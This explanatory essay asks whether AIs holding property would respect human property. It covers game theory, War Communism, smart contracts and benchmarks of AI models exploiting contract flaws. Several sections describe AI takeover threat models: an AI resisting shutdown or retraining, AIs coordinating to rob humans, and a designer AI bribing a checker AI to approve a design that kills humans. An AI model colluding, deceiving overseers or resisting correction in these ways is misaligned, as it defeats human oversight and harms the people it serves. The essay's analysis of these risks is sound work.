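# Enforcement among AIs by code and contract, and whether it could replace the law that protects humans

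## Why AIs might uphold the law that protects human property

Defenders of the property-security argument claim that AIs powerful enough to take everything humans own would leave it alone out of self-interest if they held property of their own, because the same legal order would protect both and robbing humans would weaken it. The AIs would not have to like people or share their values, so the argument appeals to people who doubt that engineers can reliably give machines good values. Several writers have put forward versions of it since 2009, with different assumptions. Critics reply that AIs could protect their property from one another through code and private agreements, and would then have no such reason to spare humans.

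### Property, contract and general law

Property is a set of rules about who may use and control land, goods and other things of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes private property as rules that assign a particular thing to a particular owner, who may use it at will and exclude everyone else, even people who need it more. The right to exclude even those with greater need matters here because a very capable AI could nearly always put a human's land or computers to more productive use than the human does.

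An agreement becomes a contract when some outside power will enforce it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe contracts as the law's basic tool for credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit whoever made it. For example, a buyer can pay in advance because a court will pursue a seller who keeps the money and sends nothing.

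General law means public rules that a common authority or coalition enforces and that protect every recognised holder of property, including the weak. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) modelled a society with no central enforcer, in which members deter wrongdoing by punishing offenders collectively. A population of AIs could therefore have general law without a state, police or judges. Expropriation means taking an owner's property without consent or compensation.

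### Why rational agents break their agreements

Contracts need an enforcer because of a problem game theorists call the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two traders have agreed to swap goods. Each must decide whether to send their goods (cooperate) or keep them (defect) without knowing what the other will do.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
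| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls 3 the temptation, 2 the reward, 0 the punishment and −1 the sucker's payoff.

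A court can change these payoffs by fining every defector some amount *f*. A lone defector then gets 3 − *f*, and two defectors get 0 − *f* each. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other trader does. If both traders expect such a fine, they cooperate and neither has to pay it.

Parties who could fight over property, with no court above them, also have reason to settle. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war when war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two parties dispute an estate worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning it by force, and a fight would cost each of them 10. Each can therefore expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. Fearon found essentially two obstacles that could stop rational parties from agreeing on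 such a division.

One is private information. Each party knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose one party says its chance of winning is really four in five and demands 75. The rival should accept the remaining 25 if the claim is true, since fighting would bring it only 10, and refuse if the claim is a bluff, but it cannot tell which is the case.

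The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can make a bargain fail even when both sides have complete information. A party that will be much stronger next year can promise today to honour an equal split, but next year it will gain by reopening the deal. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to one mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. A fast-improving AI would be an extreme case of a party that cannot commit to how it will act later.

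Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under present law, a company has a strong incentive to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has a strong incentive to prevent this, so each side does best by disabling the other first. A contract not to destroy each other would not help, because a party that had been destroyed could not sue. Anyone who thinks human property would be safe therefore has to identify something other than a court that makes robbery unprofitable for the strongest party.

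### Retirees in a law-abiding country

The economist Robin Hanson offered an answer in 2009, using the example of a person who has to leave home and choose a new country. Someone who still works would look for capable, law-abiding neighbours to trade with. Someone about to retire would care less about demand for their skills and more about whether the locals respected the savings of people who no longer produced anything. Hanson thinks humans should judge AIs as the worker would while the two are roughly matched, and as the retiree would once AIs are vastly more capable. On this view, whether AIs keep the peace matters much more than what they want.

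Hanson argued that the retirees are safe provided the AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. An AI that attacked human property would then undermine the law that protects its own.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson (2009) asked why workers today do not rob retirees, who could hardly stop them. He argued that such a theft would take effort to organise, so the victims would have to be rich enough to justify it. A first success would also make the next theft easier to organise, and everybody would have more to fear from later rounds. Retirees are also integrated with the rest of society. They would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims, and their friends and trading partners would suffer from their loss. Hanson expected the same restraint from AIs as long as they stayed integrated with human society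 and gained power gradually and peacefully.

Retirees are an easy case, though, because workers love their parents and most expect to retire themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. Hanson's implicit reply, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, is that the institutions that have reduced war and theft between distant strangers depend far more on ways to make commitments and monitor key acts than on empathy or likeness. That seems right about trade between, say, Danes and Koreans. But the argument then depends entirely on AIs and humans sharing the same means of commitment and monitoring, and AIs might have better ones to use among themselves.

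### Law as a promise to side with the victim

Katja Grace, a researcher known for large surveys of AI scientists, at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, then worked out why it might hold. On a simple calculation, an AI would rob a human if the gain from the property exceeded the trouble of taking it plus the value of anything the human might have produced with it. Grace pointed out that this calculation describes one powerful AI facing one person, and that when there are many of each, the AI also has to consider the other AIs.

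Suppose no member of a group is stronger than all the others together. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Grace explains that law ends this because a very large number of agents commit in advance to taking the victim's side whenever a smaller party tries to dominate another. The strong then leave the weak alone because the agents committed to defending the weak are much stronger.

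This leaves open whether the large group would itself decide to rob the weak. Grace gives two reasons why it usually would not, and neither depends on human psychology.

- Leaving the group is dangerous. The majority punishes defectors, so plotters are safe only if they bring a majority over at the same moment. To do that they must approach a great many agents, any of whom may report them, and those who keep quiet risk punishment too. A bigger plot is also easier to detect.
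- Success is less attractive than it looks. After a majority has robbed one minority, its members belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities. Many of them would have to expect a real chance of being in the next one. Some may be confident that they would always stay on the winning side, but the plotters need a majority, and every agent that lacks this confidence is harder to recruit.

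It is hard to say how much of the stability of actual societies comes from these two mechanisms. Compassion and conformity may account for a good part of it, and AIs might have less of either. Grace herself acknowledged that the safety of the elderly is poor evidence for the power of law, because people would mostly spare them anyway. Better evidence would come from groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. It seemed to her that the law usually protects even these groups far better than lawlessness would, but she had not studied the matter closely and granted that some of them have fared terribly.

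Grace argues that the weak are safe as long as power lies with many agents who find it hard to conspire, so human weakness is not the main danger. Three AIs that held as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover far more easily than millions could, and an obvious dividing line between AIs and humans would make it easier still.

### Secure property as a focal point

Guive Assadi gives the fullest recent statement of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi wants the law to let AIs earn wages, own things and make contracts, so that they have something to lose from a revolt.

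The argument relies on the idea of a focal point, an arrangement that people or AIs settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Drivers in France keep to the right because other drivers there do. Driving is a coordination game, in which a player gains by doing what the others do, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player gains by defecting whatever the other player does. An established rule in a coordination game can last for as long as everyone expects it to. Assadi thinks the security of property is a rule of this kind. It does not require affection, a balance of force, or trade between owners. It also does not come from instinct. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers commonly force a successful hunter to share the kill, at first by ridicule and as a last resort by murder.

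If AIs seized humans' property, each AI would have a new reason to worry that its own property wasn't safe. Others would work and invest less under the same threat, so there would also be less for it to buy. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have to compare how many it could buy by working and investing with how many it could expect to get from a risky revolution.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have the votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that fellow feeling partly stops them, but thinks the bigger reason is that such a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere.

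That may be so, but the example cannot show it, because other explanations fit equally well. Split among some 340 million Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each, and modest sympathy for Alaskans, or modest fear of armed ones, would be enough to deter most people. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, made a related point in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He said that Alaskans would put up some fight and that other Americans can easily picture themselves in their place, whereas an AI that does all the useful work might not see itself in a human who does none. Assadi answered that weak groups have often inflicted significant losses on their conquerors, and that less capable AIs would soon be in the humans' position, since they would expect newer models to make them obsolete.

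Assadi's case is stronger in one respect if humans own only a small share of the world's wealth. Suppose they owned 1 percent and AIs owned the other 99. Seizing the human share would make the AIs about 1 percent richer on average. If the seizure also raised each AI's chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point, the AIs would lose on average, even before counting the cost of the fight or any fall in production. The smaller the human share, the smaller the extra risk that should deter an AI from seizing it. This arithmetic does not show whether a seizure would raise that risk at all.

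### The evidence from War Communism

Assadi uses Russia as an example of what happens when property rights collapse. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. Assadi says in the AXRP interview that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people.

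The economic historians Harrison and Markevich (2012) give figures in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* for the territory that later became the Soviet Union, with 1913 set at 100.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 |
| National income per head | 77 | 47 | 41 | 41 | 37 |

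Assadi's numbers are fairly close to these. A fall of 80 percent is about right for large-scale industry but a little high for all industry, which lost roughly three quarters of its output when small workshops are counted. Farm output fell by 37 percent between 1917 and 1920, close to Assadi's figure for grain. Assadi may understate the fall in wages. Harrison and Markevich cite an estimate that money wages sank to 4 percent of their prewar real value, although workers also lived on barter and whatever stocks they could find.

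It is harder to say how much of this the confiscations caused. The economy had already shrunk during the world war, and after 1917 it suffered a civil war, the loss of Ukraine, inflation above 20 percent a month and, in 1921, terrible weather. But the timing suggests that the fighting was not the only cause. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, found that output fell most steeply before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies, and that the fall was concentrated in the sectors subject to nationalisation. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut their sowing by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12 percent in provinces without any. Harrison and Markevich think it likely that confiscation and rule by decree were the first cause of the disruption, but warn that there is still no definitive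 study. Recovery began only in 1922, with a better harvest and after the government had let markets reopen. By 1925/26 national income was back to 96 percent of its 1913 level.

War Communism is good evidence that mass expropriation can ruin an economy, but weaker evidence about the effects of robbing people who do no work. Peasants stopped growing surplus grain because the state would have taken it. Humans who lived off the labour of AIs would produce nothing themselves, so robbing them would slow production only if it made the AIs afraid for their own property.

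The seizure of the Russian aristocracy's estates is a closer parallel, since the owners did little of the farming. Peasant communities took most of that land, and they often also took the fields of neighbours who had earlier left the commune to farm on their own. The state's seizures spread too, from the banks in January 1918 to large-scale industry in June, and by November 1920 to workshops with one or two workers. This gives some support to the fear that expropriation spreads beyond its first victims. But the Bolsheviks wanted to abolish private property, while AIs that robbed humans would presumably want to keep private property for themselves.

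### What Assadi's version assumes

Assadi's argument requires many AIs, none able to seize everything alone. A single AI that had become more powerful than everyone else would have no partners to frighten, and Assadi accepts that it would have no self-interested reason to hold back.

The argument also depends on change being gradual. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips, at only 5 to 10 percent, because past progress relied on ever more computing power and on outside data. If that is right, AIs with uneven skills will work alongside people for a long time and come to depend on the existing property system. Assadi warns of the opposite case with the example of nineteenth-century Tasmania, where European settlers suddenly met a people with far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate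 with. The settlers slaughtered many of them and removed the rest to a penal colony. The argument is weaker for anyone who expects AI to advance much faster than Assadi does.

Assadi's argument does not require human labour to have any value, since humans could live entirely on income from what they own. Salib and Goldstein also want to give AIs property and contract rights, but they rely on trade between AIs and humans to keep the peace. In their model, each side gains more from many small exchanges over a long period than from a victory that would end them. They expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that does every job better than a human may gain by leaving some jobs to humans and spending its time where its lead is greatest.

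The two arguments would fail in different circumstances. Salib and Goldstein's argument would lose most of its force if AIs no longer had any use for human work, but Assadi's would be unaffected. If one AI dominated all the others, Assadi's argument would fail, while Salib and Goldstein's could in principle hold for as long as that AI still wanted to trade.

Assadi's argument is most open to challenge on how AIs would deal with one another. A robbery alarms other owners because they judge what their neighbours will do from what those neighbours have already done. Assadi grants that AIs with no coordination problems would have no reason to preserve property rights, since those rights serve to solve such problems. But Assadi expects that AIs, though better at coordinating than humans, would still face private information and the commitment problem.

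## The argument that AIs could secure property without that law

Critics of the property-security argument mostly accept that an AI with valuable property would want protection from other AIs. But they doubt that it would need general law for this, since AIs might protect their property from one another in other ways. This reply, called the substitution argument, developed piecemeal between 2008 and 2025.

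### Dai's reply to Hanson

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, had the underlying idea before Hanson wrote about retirees. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that want to do the same. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and some good deals will fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which removes some of those problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff act in the owners' interest. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better, since they could create a third AI to act for both. Presumably they could build it to want exactly what they had agreed on, so it would need little supervision.

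Hanson's hopeful conclusion about retirees, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), depends on robots using "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. Dai later replied that this condition would probably fail, because AIs that could combine their goals into one would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai concluded that, to the extent AIs are likely to have this ability, efforts to make today's legal institutions last into the AI era are probably futile.

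Dai thinks human cooperation usually fails because people cannot enforce deals, and less often because they cannot agree on terms. Suppose a strong country has a 90 percent chance of conquering a weak one in a war that would cost each $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting the strong country take over unless it came up ten. But if it did come up ten, the strong country could go to war anyway, which would cut the weak country's overall chance of survival from 10 percent to 1 percent. So the weak country should refuse to roll. Two AIs that could irrevocably bind themselves to the result could avoid the war without a court to enforce the deal.

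AIs may not be this good at binding themselves. Dai's main example assumes that an AI can isolate the part of itself that represents its goals, but in a neural network that part may be hard to separate from the rest. A program that can copy itself to any computer may also be harder to punish than a person with one body. Dai argues more generally that developers can explore a far wider range of minds than evolution did. Some of those minds should coordinate much better than humans, which would help them outcompete the rest.

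That seems plausible, but it leaves open when AIs would gain this ability. If they gain it gradually, they may own a great deal, and rely on human law to keep it, long before they can do without that law. Dai could then be wrong about the period in which humans hand over control, even if he is right about the distant future.

Dai also argued that merging poses a problem for AI safety. An AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals cannot easily merge with one that doesn't, so if merging is a competitive advantage, the AIs that stay under human control will lack it.

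### Why humans might be unable to take part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that humans could not join such arrangements. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 34, he wrote that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes among superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, because humans cannot reason reliably about the code of such AIs. He argued that in a world of 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, the natural outcome would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

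The next item on the list shows how this might happen. Suppose people ask one AI to design very small machines and, because they don't trust it, ask a second AI to check the designs. Secretly, the designer wants only staples and the checker wants only paperclips. The designer may not know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that will kill the humans. Yudkowsky also gave a version that needs less exotic reasoning, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. A superhuman checker could see that the new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but the humans would know only that the design had been approved.

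Yudkowsky called the outcome in item 34 natural and obvious but gave no model of it. An arrangement in which the 20 superintelligences and humanity all respect one another's property might also be stable. So Assadi's claim that secure property is a focal point and Yudkowsky's claim are rival guesses about which arrangement AIs would settle on.

Item 34 also does not show that an agreement protects only those who can take part in it. If an agreement works by each party reading the others' code, someone who cannot read the code cannot help to run it. But an infant can own a house without understanding the deed, because other people enforce the infant's rights. Humans could be in the same position among AIs if the AIs had some reason to enforce humans' rights.

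### The fullest version

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine two AIs that divide things up between them and agree not to touch each other's share without negotiating first. The AIs would not have to accept that most of the Earth belongs to humans, if the humans could not put up much of a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either AI would regard the other as a thief for robbing humans, any more than people think worse of a farmer who takes eggs from a hen.

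Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways the AIs could come to trust each other. Each might inspect the other's mind to check whether it intended to steal. If existing minds proved too hard to read, the AIs might redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Or they might jointly oversee the construction of a third AI to represent them both. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this could be a lot of trouble, but think it would be worth it, because many new deals become possible once the parties can guarantee that nobody will break them. They argue that humans could not join in, because people could neither propose a trustworthy design for a mind nor distinguish an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

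Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey whatever the mice choose by running across a board. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, regardless of the laws. This is surely right about mice, but the example assumes that the human residents have no use for a law that protects mice. Defenders of the property-security argument hold that AIs would have a use for the law that protects humans.

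Assadi doubts that these methods would make coordination perfect enough for AIs to do without property rights. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party might hide a back door in an AI that several had built together. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said merging is the kind of thing people talk about because it sounds cool. But Assadi thought it would clearly be useful to simulate a prospective business partner in a thousand situations and see whether the partner ever committed fraud. AIs could then judge partners by something other than their record.

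### The five premises

Put together, these writings suggest an argument with five premises.

1. Several AIs of comparable power hold property.
2. Some device makes their holdings safe enough from one another.
3. The device does not itself depend on general law.
4. Humans are not parties to it.
5. Taking property from humans does not weaken it.

If all five are true, AIs have no property-security reason to spare humans.

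A small example shows what each premise adds to the argument. AI A holds 60 units of property, AI B holds 40 and a human, H, holds 10. The units measure wealth, not fighting strength. In this example, A and B could do each other serious damage, and either could easily overpower H. Can A and B protect their holdings from each other while leaving H's unprotected?

Under general law, B and everyone else would side with H if A seized H's 10 units. If a private device covered only A and B, B would act only when A seized any of B's own 40 units.

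Suppose A and B rob H together and split the proceeds in proportion to what they already own. A then has 66 units and B has 44, so each is 10 percent richer, but the robbery also creates a probability *p* that each of them will later lose everything. A's expected holdings are then 66 × (1 − *p*) units, which is less than the 60 it started with if *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. The threshold for B is the same. Leaving aside the cost of the robbery itself, A and B should rob H only if the extra risk is below that threshold.

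This means the device in the second premise doesn't have to be perfect. If robbing H would carry a 15 percent risk without the device and a 7 percent risk with it, the device is good enough to make robbery worthwhile. The objection that AIs will never coordinate flawlessly therefore weakens the substitution argument less than it might seem to. But the highest risk at which robbery is worthwhile falls as humans become relatively poorer, so the device would then have to be more reliable.

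The third premise matters because a device might rely on courts or police. A and B would then have to keep those institutions working, and if the same institutions protected H, robbing H could damage the institutions. The fourth premise excludes the case in which H can sign up and have the 10 units protected like everyone else's.

The fifth premise is about what B would learn from the robbery. B might conclude that A robs anyone it can, or only that A robs those outside the agreement. A and B would also need a rule for dividing H's property, as well as one for respecting their own, because A's lead over B would grow from 20 units to 30 if A kept all 10 units.

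*Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises a version of this problem while defending the law's power to protect humans. In it, Grace warned that if an obvious line separated the victims of a robbery from everyone else, others could regard the robbery as a special case and not a precedent. Grace thought it would be terrible for humans and AIs to use different legal systems, as foreign nations do. A device that only AIs could use would draw such a line between AIs and humans. Assadi answers that AIs may differ greatly in how well they coordinate. If only skilled coordinators had property rights, some AIs would then be excluded along with humans, and it would be harder for everyone to agree where the line fell.

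### What would remain uncertain

The substitution argument does not show that AIs would rob humans. They might care about people, or at least dislike stealing from them. They might also want to trade with humans directly, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

People who doubt this often point out that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) rejects the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer. Ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a wage. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so they would not face that obstacle. In the example, though, trade protects H only while H has something that A or B would rather buy than take.

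The failure of this argument would not by itself make humans safe. If A and B found no private way to secure their property, they might write a law that recognised only AIs as owners. Many human societies had courts and secure property rights for citizens but treated slaves as property.

The dispute is moot if one AI dominates, because that AI would have no rival to protect its property from. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which a single AI controls everything with one in which many AIs hold roughly equal power for a long time.

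Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether one AI will come to dominate. For this purpose, they count any amount of machinery as one AI if it doesn't seriously compete with itself. A million copies of a model, all working toward the same end, would therefore be one AI. Several AIs can also become one by merging. If A and B handed everything they owned to a successor, H would face a single AI with 100 units and no rivals.

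### Three questions to ask of any device

Whether A and B can do without general law depends on what their device can protect, what enforces it, and who can join it. A device might protect money very well and do nothing for land or computers. Something has to stop a party that tries to break or evade the device, and that may turn out to be a court. A device might exclude H because humans cannot use it, or only because A and B prefer to keep H out.

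An ordinary strongroom could have two locks, with A and B each holding one key. This can control what happens to the gold inside, but not what happens to A's factories or what A does elsewhere. It depends on thick steel and on somebody to stop A from drilling in, which for human owners usually means the police. H could use a key as well as A or B, so they could exclude H from the arrangement only by refusing to fit a third lock.

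## Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program, usually run on a blockchain, that holds assets and transfers them when coded conditions are met. Like a strongroom with two locks, it enforces an agreement without anyone having to judge who is in the right.

The cryptographer Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, before blockchains existed. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997), he proposed building the terms of a contract into machines and software so that anyone who breached it would lose more than they gained. The vending machine was a forerunner of the idea. Anyone with coins can buy from it, and it is secure as long as the money inside is worth less than the trouble of breaking in. Szabo also imagined a car bought on credit that starts only for the holder of the right digital key. If the borrower stops paying, the software gives control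 of the car to the bank. Once the loan is repaid, the software permanently removes the bank's access.

Szabo wanted methods that would work without the police, partly because nobody can arrest or imprison anyone over the internet. He thought smart contracts should withstand careless vandals and people who would break a deal for profit, but he set aside attackers, such as armies, that are willing to sacrifice large resources, because ordinary contracts rarely face them. Two AIs that wanted to be safe from each other would have to worry about such attackers.

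### How a blockchain enforces a deal

Suppose A agrees to sell B some computing time for 10 units of a digital currency. Supplying it costs A 8 units. If B pays first, A can keep the 10 and supply nothing. If A supplies the computing time first, B can refuse to pay. A smart contract avoids both problems in five steps.

1. A and B each have a private key, which is a long secret number, and a public key that matches it. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on an instruction to move funds, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.
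2. A shared ledger records who holds what. On paper, such records might sit in a city hall. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* explains that a blockchain instead keeps them on every computer that runs its software, with no central authority. These computers accept a transfer only if the signature is valid and the funds exist, and they follow a common procedure to agree on the order of transfers.
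3. A and B put a program on the ledger that contains the terms of their deal. B signs a transfer of 10 to the program, and A signs a transfer of 5 as a deposit. Neither can now withdraw the money with its own key, because the program contains no instruction that would allow it. The program holds the money in escrow, as a solicitor might hold the price of a house until the sale goes through.
4. The program has no access to A's computers, so it needs an oracle, a source that tells it what has happened outside the ledger. The oracle reports whether A supplied the computing time before the deadline.
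5. If the oracle reports that A did, the program pays A the 10 and returns the deposit. If not, B gets the 10 back and receives A's deposit as compensation.

Every computer in the network runs the same program and reaches the same result. A can't stop the transfer by refusing to cooperate. It would have to win over or overpower most of the network, or break the cryptography.

With an honest oracle, A gains 2 by delivering and loses 5 by not delivering. A would deliver even without the deposit, since 2 is better than nothing, but the deposit matters if A gets a better offer. Suppose another buyer offers A 14 for the same computing time. Without a deposit, A would drop B and earn 6. With the deposit, dropping B would earn A only 6 − 5 = 1, so A does better to deliver to B. The other buyer would have to offer more than 15 to change that. The deposit works like the fine that a court could impose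 on a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that A hands over the money in advance, so nobody has to collect it later.

### Bribing the oracle

A has another option, which is to supply nothing and pay the oracle to report that it delivered.

| What A does | What A gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Delivers | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Doesn't deliver, and the oracle is honest | −5 |
| Doesn't deliver, and bribes the oracle with *b* | 10 − *b* |

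Bribing the oracle earns A more than honest delivery if 10 − *b* is more than 2, so A profits from cheating whenever the oracle will lie for less than 8. A and B cannot prevent this fraud by agreeing on a larger deposit, because A gets its deposit back if the oracle lies.

A larger deposit from A would also give B more reason to bribe the oracle. After A has delivered, B could bribe the oracle to report that A hadn't. B would then keep the computing time, recover its 10 and collect A's 5, so it would gain from any bribe below 15. If the program destroyed forfeited deposits instead of paying them to B, B would gain only from bribes below 10.

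A and B can make lying more expensive. If they use five oracles and follow the majority, A would have to bribe three of them for less than 8 in total. They might also require each oracle to post its own deposit, which it forfeits if it lies. But then somebody has to decide whether the oracle lied, and A could bribe that judge too.

Large stakes make the problem harder. If A had sold computing time to 1,000 buyers on the same terms, and all of them relied on one oracle, A could profitably spend almost 8,000 on a single bribe. The bribe would not have to be money. In Yudkowsky's story, a designer AI promises half the universe to the AI checking its work, which is in the position of a bribed oracle.

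Some contracts need no oracle. If A and B want to swap one digital token for another, the program can check both tokens on the ledger and carry out both transfers together or not at all. Smart contracts are most reliable for swaps like this and for loans secured by tokens that the program already holds.

### Property outside the ledger

Most of what AIs would want to protect, such as land, power stations and computers, exists outside any ledger. A blockchain can record that one AI owns a factory, but the record will not stop another AI's machines from seizing it.

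A and B could try to get round this with a pact. Each would lock up a deposit and forfeit it if an oracle reported that it had attacked the other. Suppose A holds 60 units of property and B holds 40, as in the earlier example, and each locks up 30 on the ledger, where the other can't seize them. That leaves 30 of A's units and 10 of B's exposed to attack. If B seized A's 30 units, it would forfeit its own 30 and gain nothing. With deposits of 25, A would have 35 units exposed, and B would gain 10 by seizing them and forfeiting its deposit.

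In this simple case, where attacks are free and always succeed, the two deposits must total at least 60. That is more than half of what A and B own together, and neither could spend it on factories or chips. Real attacks are costly and may fail, so smaller deposits might be enough. But the threat of losing a deposit deters an attack only if the deposit would otherwise keep its value, and a war between the two largest owners might well make the currency worthless. Deposits seem much better suited to deals that are small relative to the parties' wealth.

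### Events that nobody coded

Suppose A's contract with B requires 100 hours of computing by Friday, and a power cut stops A after 95 hours, when it has spent 7.6. A court might well let A collect most of the price, but the program will pay A nothing and give A's deposit to B. A therefore loses 12.6, and B gets 95 hours of computing for free.

A and B could have avoided this by writing a contract with hourly payment. They would then have needed rules for slow machines, late data from B, and much else. Szabo noted that most contract disputes involve something the parties failed to foresee or specify. Even the car loan needs an exception, since the software shouldn't disable the car while the borrower is driving down the freeway at 75 miles an hour.

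Very capable AIs could presumably foresee more of the cases a contract needs to cover than human lawyers do. But the other parties to the contract would also be very capable AIs, and they might search it for cases it left out. The parties could leave some terms in ordinary language and appoint an AI judge to interpret them, but somebody could then bribe or deceive the judge.

### Flaws in the code

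A program can also fail to carry out terms that the parties did agree on. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* traces continuing thefts to the way contracts work on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The code is permanent once deployed, runs by itself, and often controls large sums. Most of a network can agree to overrule a contract, as Ethereum's users did in 2016 after a theft from a fund called The DAO, but this is rare.

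The code is usually public as well, so anyone can look for mistakes in it. In November 2025 a thief used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading digital currencies. *Beyond Copying* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company SlowMist had recorded 2,277 incidents and about $38.6 billion in losses by September 2026. Those figures cover the whole blockchain industry, not just flawed contracts.

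AI agents have quickly become good at finding and exploiting such mistakes. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed since 2020 and had ten AI models try to rob them again in a simulator. The models robbed 207 of them. The models might have read about some of these thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Three of the models together still robbed 56 percent of these.

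Xiao and colleagues then gave two of the models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two flaws, which together would have let a thief take $3,694. One was in a function that should only have estimated a user's rewards but also gave the user extra tokens. A real thief exploited the other flaw four days after the models found it. Running one of the models on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, so a thief using it would have made a small profit.

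Later models did better. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) reported results on a test built from 117 serious flaws that auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 percent at draining money from the flawed contracts, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which was about six months older. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested several Anthropic models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to rob all 12. It took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model.

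Models have been worse at repairing contracts than at stealing from them. On *CyberChainBench*, a test published in June 2026, no model repaired more than 21.3 percent of the contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack 98.9 percent of the time, but only 1.1 percent of its repairs passed because nearly all of them also broke the contract for ordinary users.

These results don't mean that AI agents can rob most smart contracts, because nearly all the contracts tested had a serious flaw that someone had already found. Of 2,849 contracts with no known flaw, the models found problems in fewer than one in a thousand. OpenAI notes that the most heavily used contracts get far more scrutiny than the ones in its test and may be harder to exploit.

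Copying also explains part of the success. Peng and colleagues rebuilt 203 flawed contracts and altered them so that the published attack no longer worked but the flaw remained. They gave AI agents the public answers to see whether the agents could adapt them. The alterations lowered the agents' success at finding, exploiting and repairing the flaws by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Copying is less likely to explain Cheng and colleagues' results, because their 12 contracts were too recent for the models to have learned about the thefts in training.

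Better tools will help defenders too. AIs could write a mathematical proof that a contract's code does exactly what its specification requires, which would rule out many of the contract flaws in these tests. But the proof wouldn't show that the specification covered everything the parties cared about.

AIs also can't easily rely on smart contracts for long-term protection. A ten-year contract has to hold against every model that appears in those ten years, even though its code may be fixed from the start. An AI could sign it in good faith, become much more capable, and then find a way to defeat it. Smart contracts only partly solve the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, because they can stop a party from going back on its word only if it doesn't become capable enough to get around the code.

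### Bargaining over coded contracts

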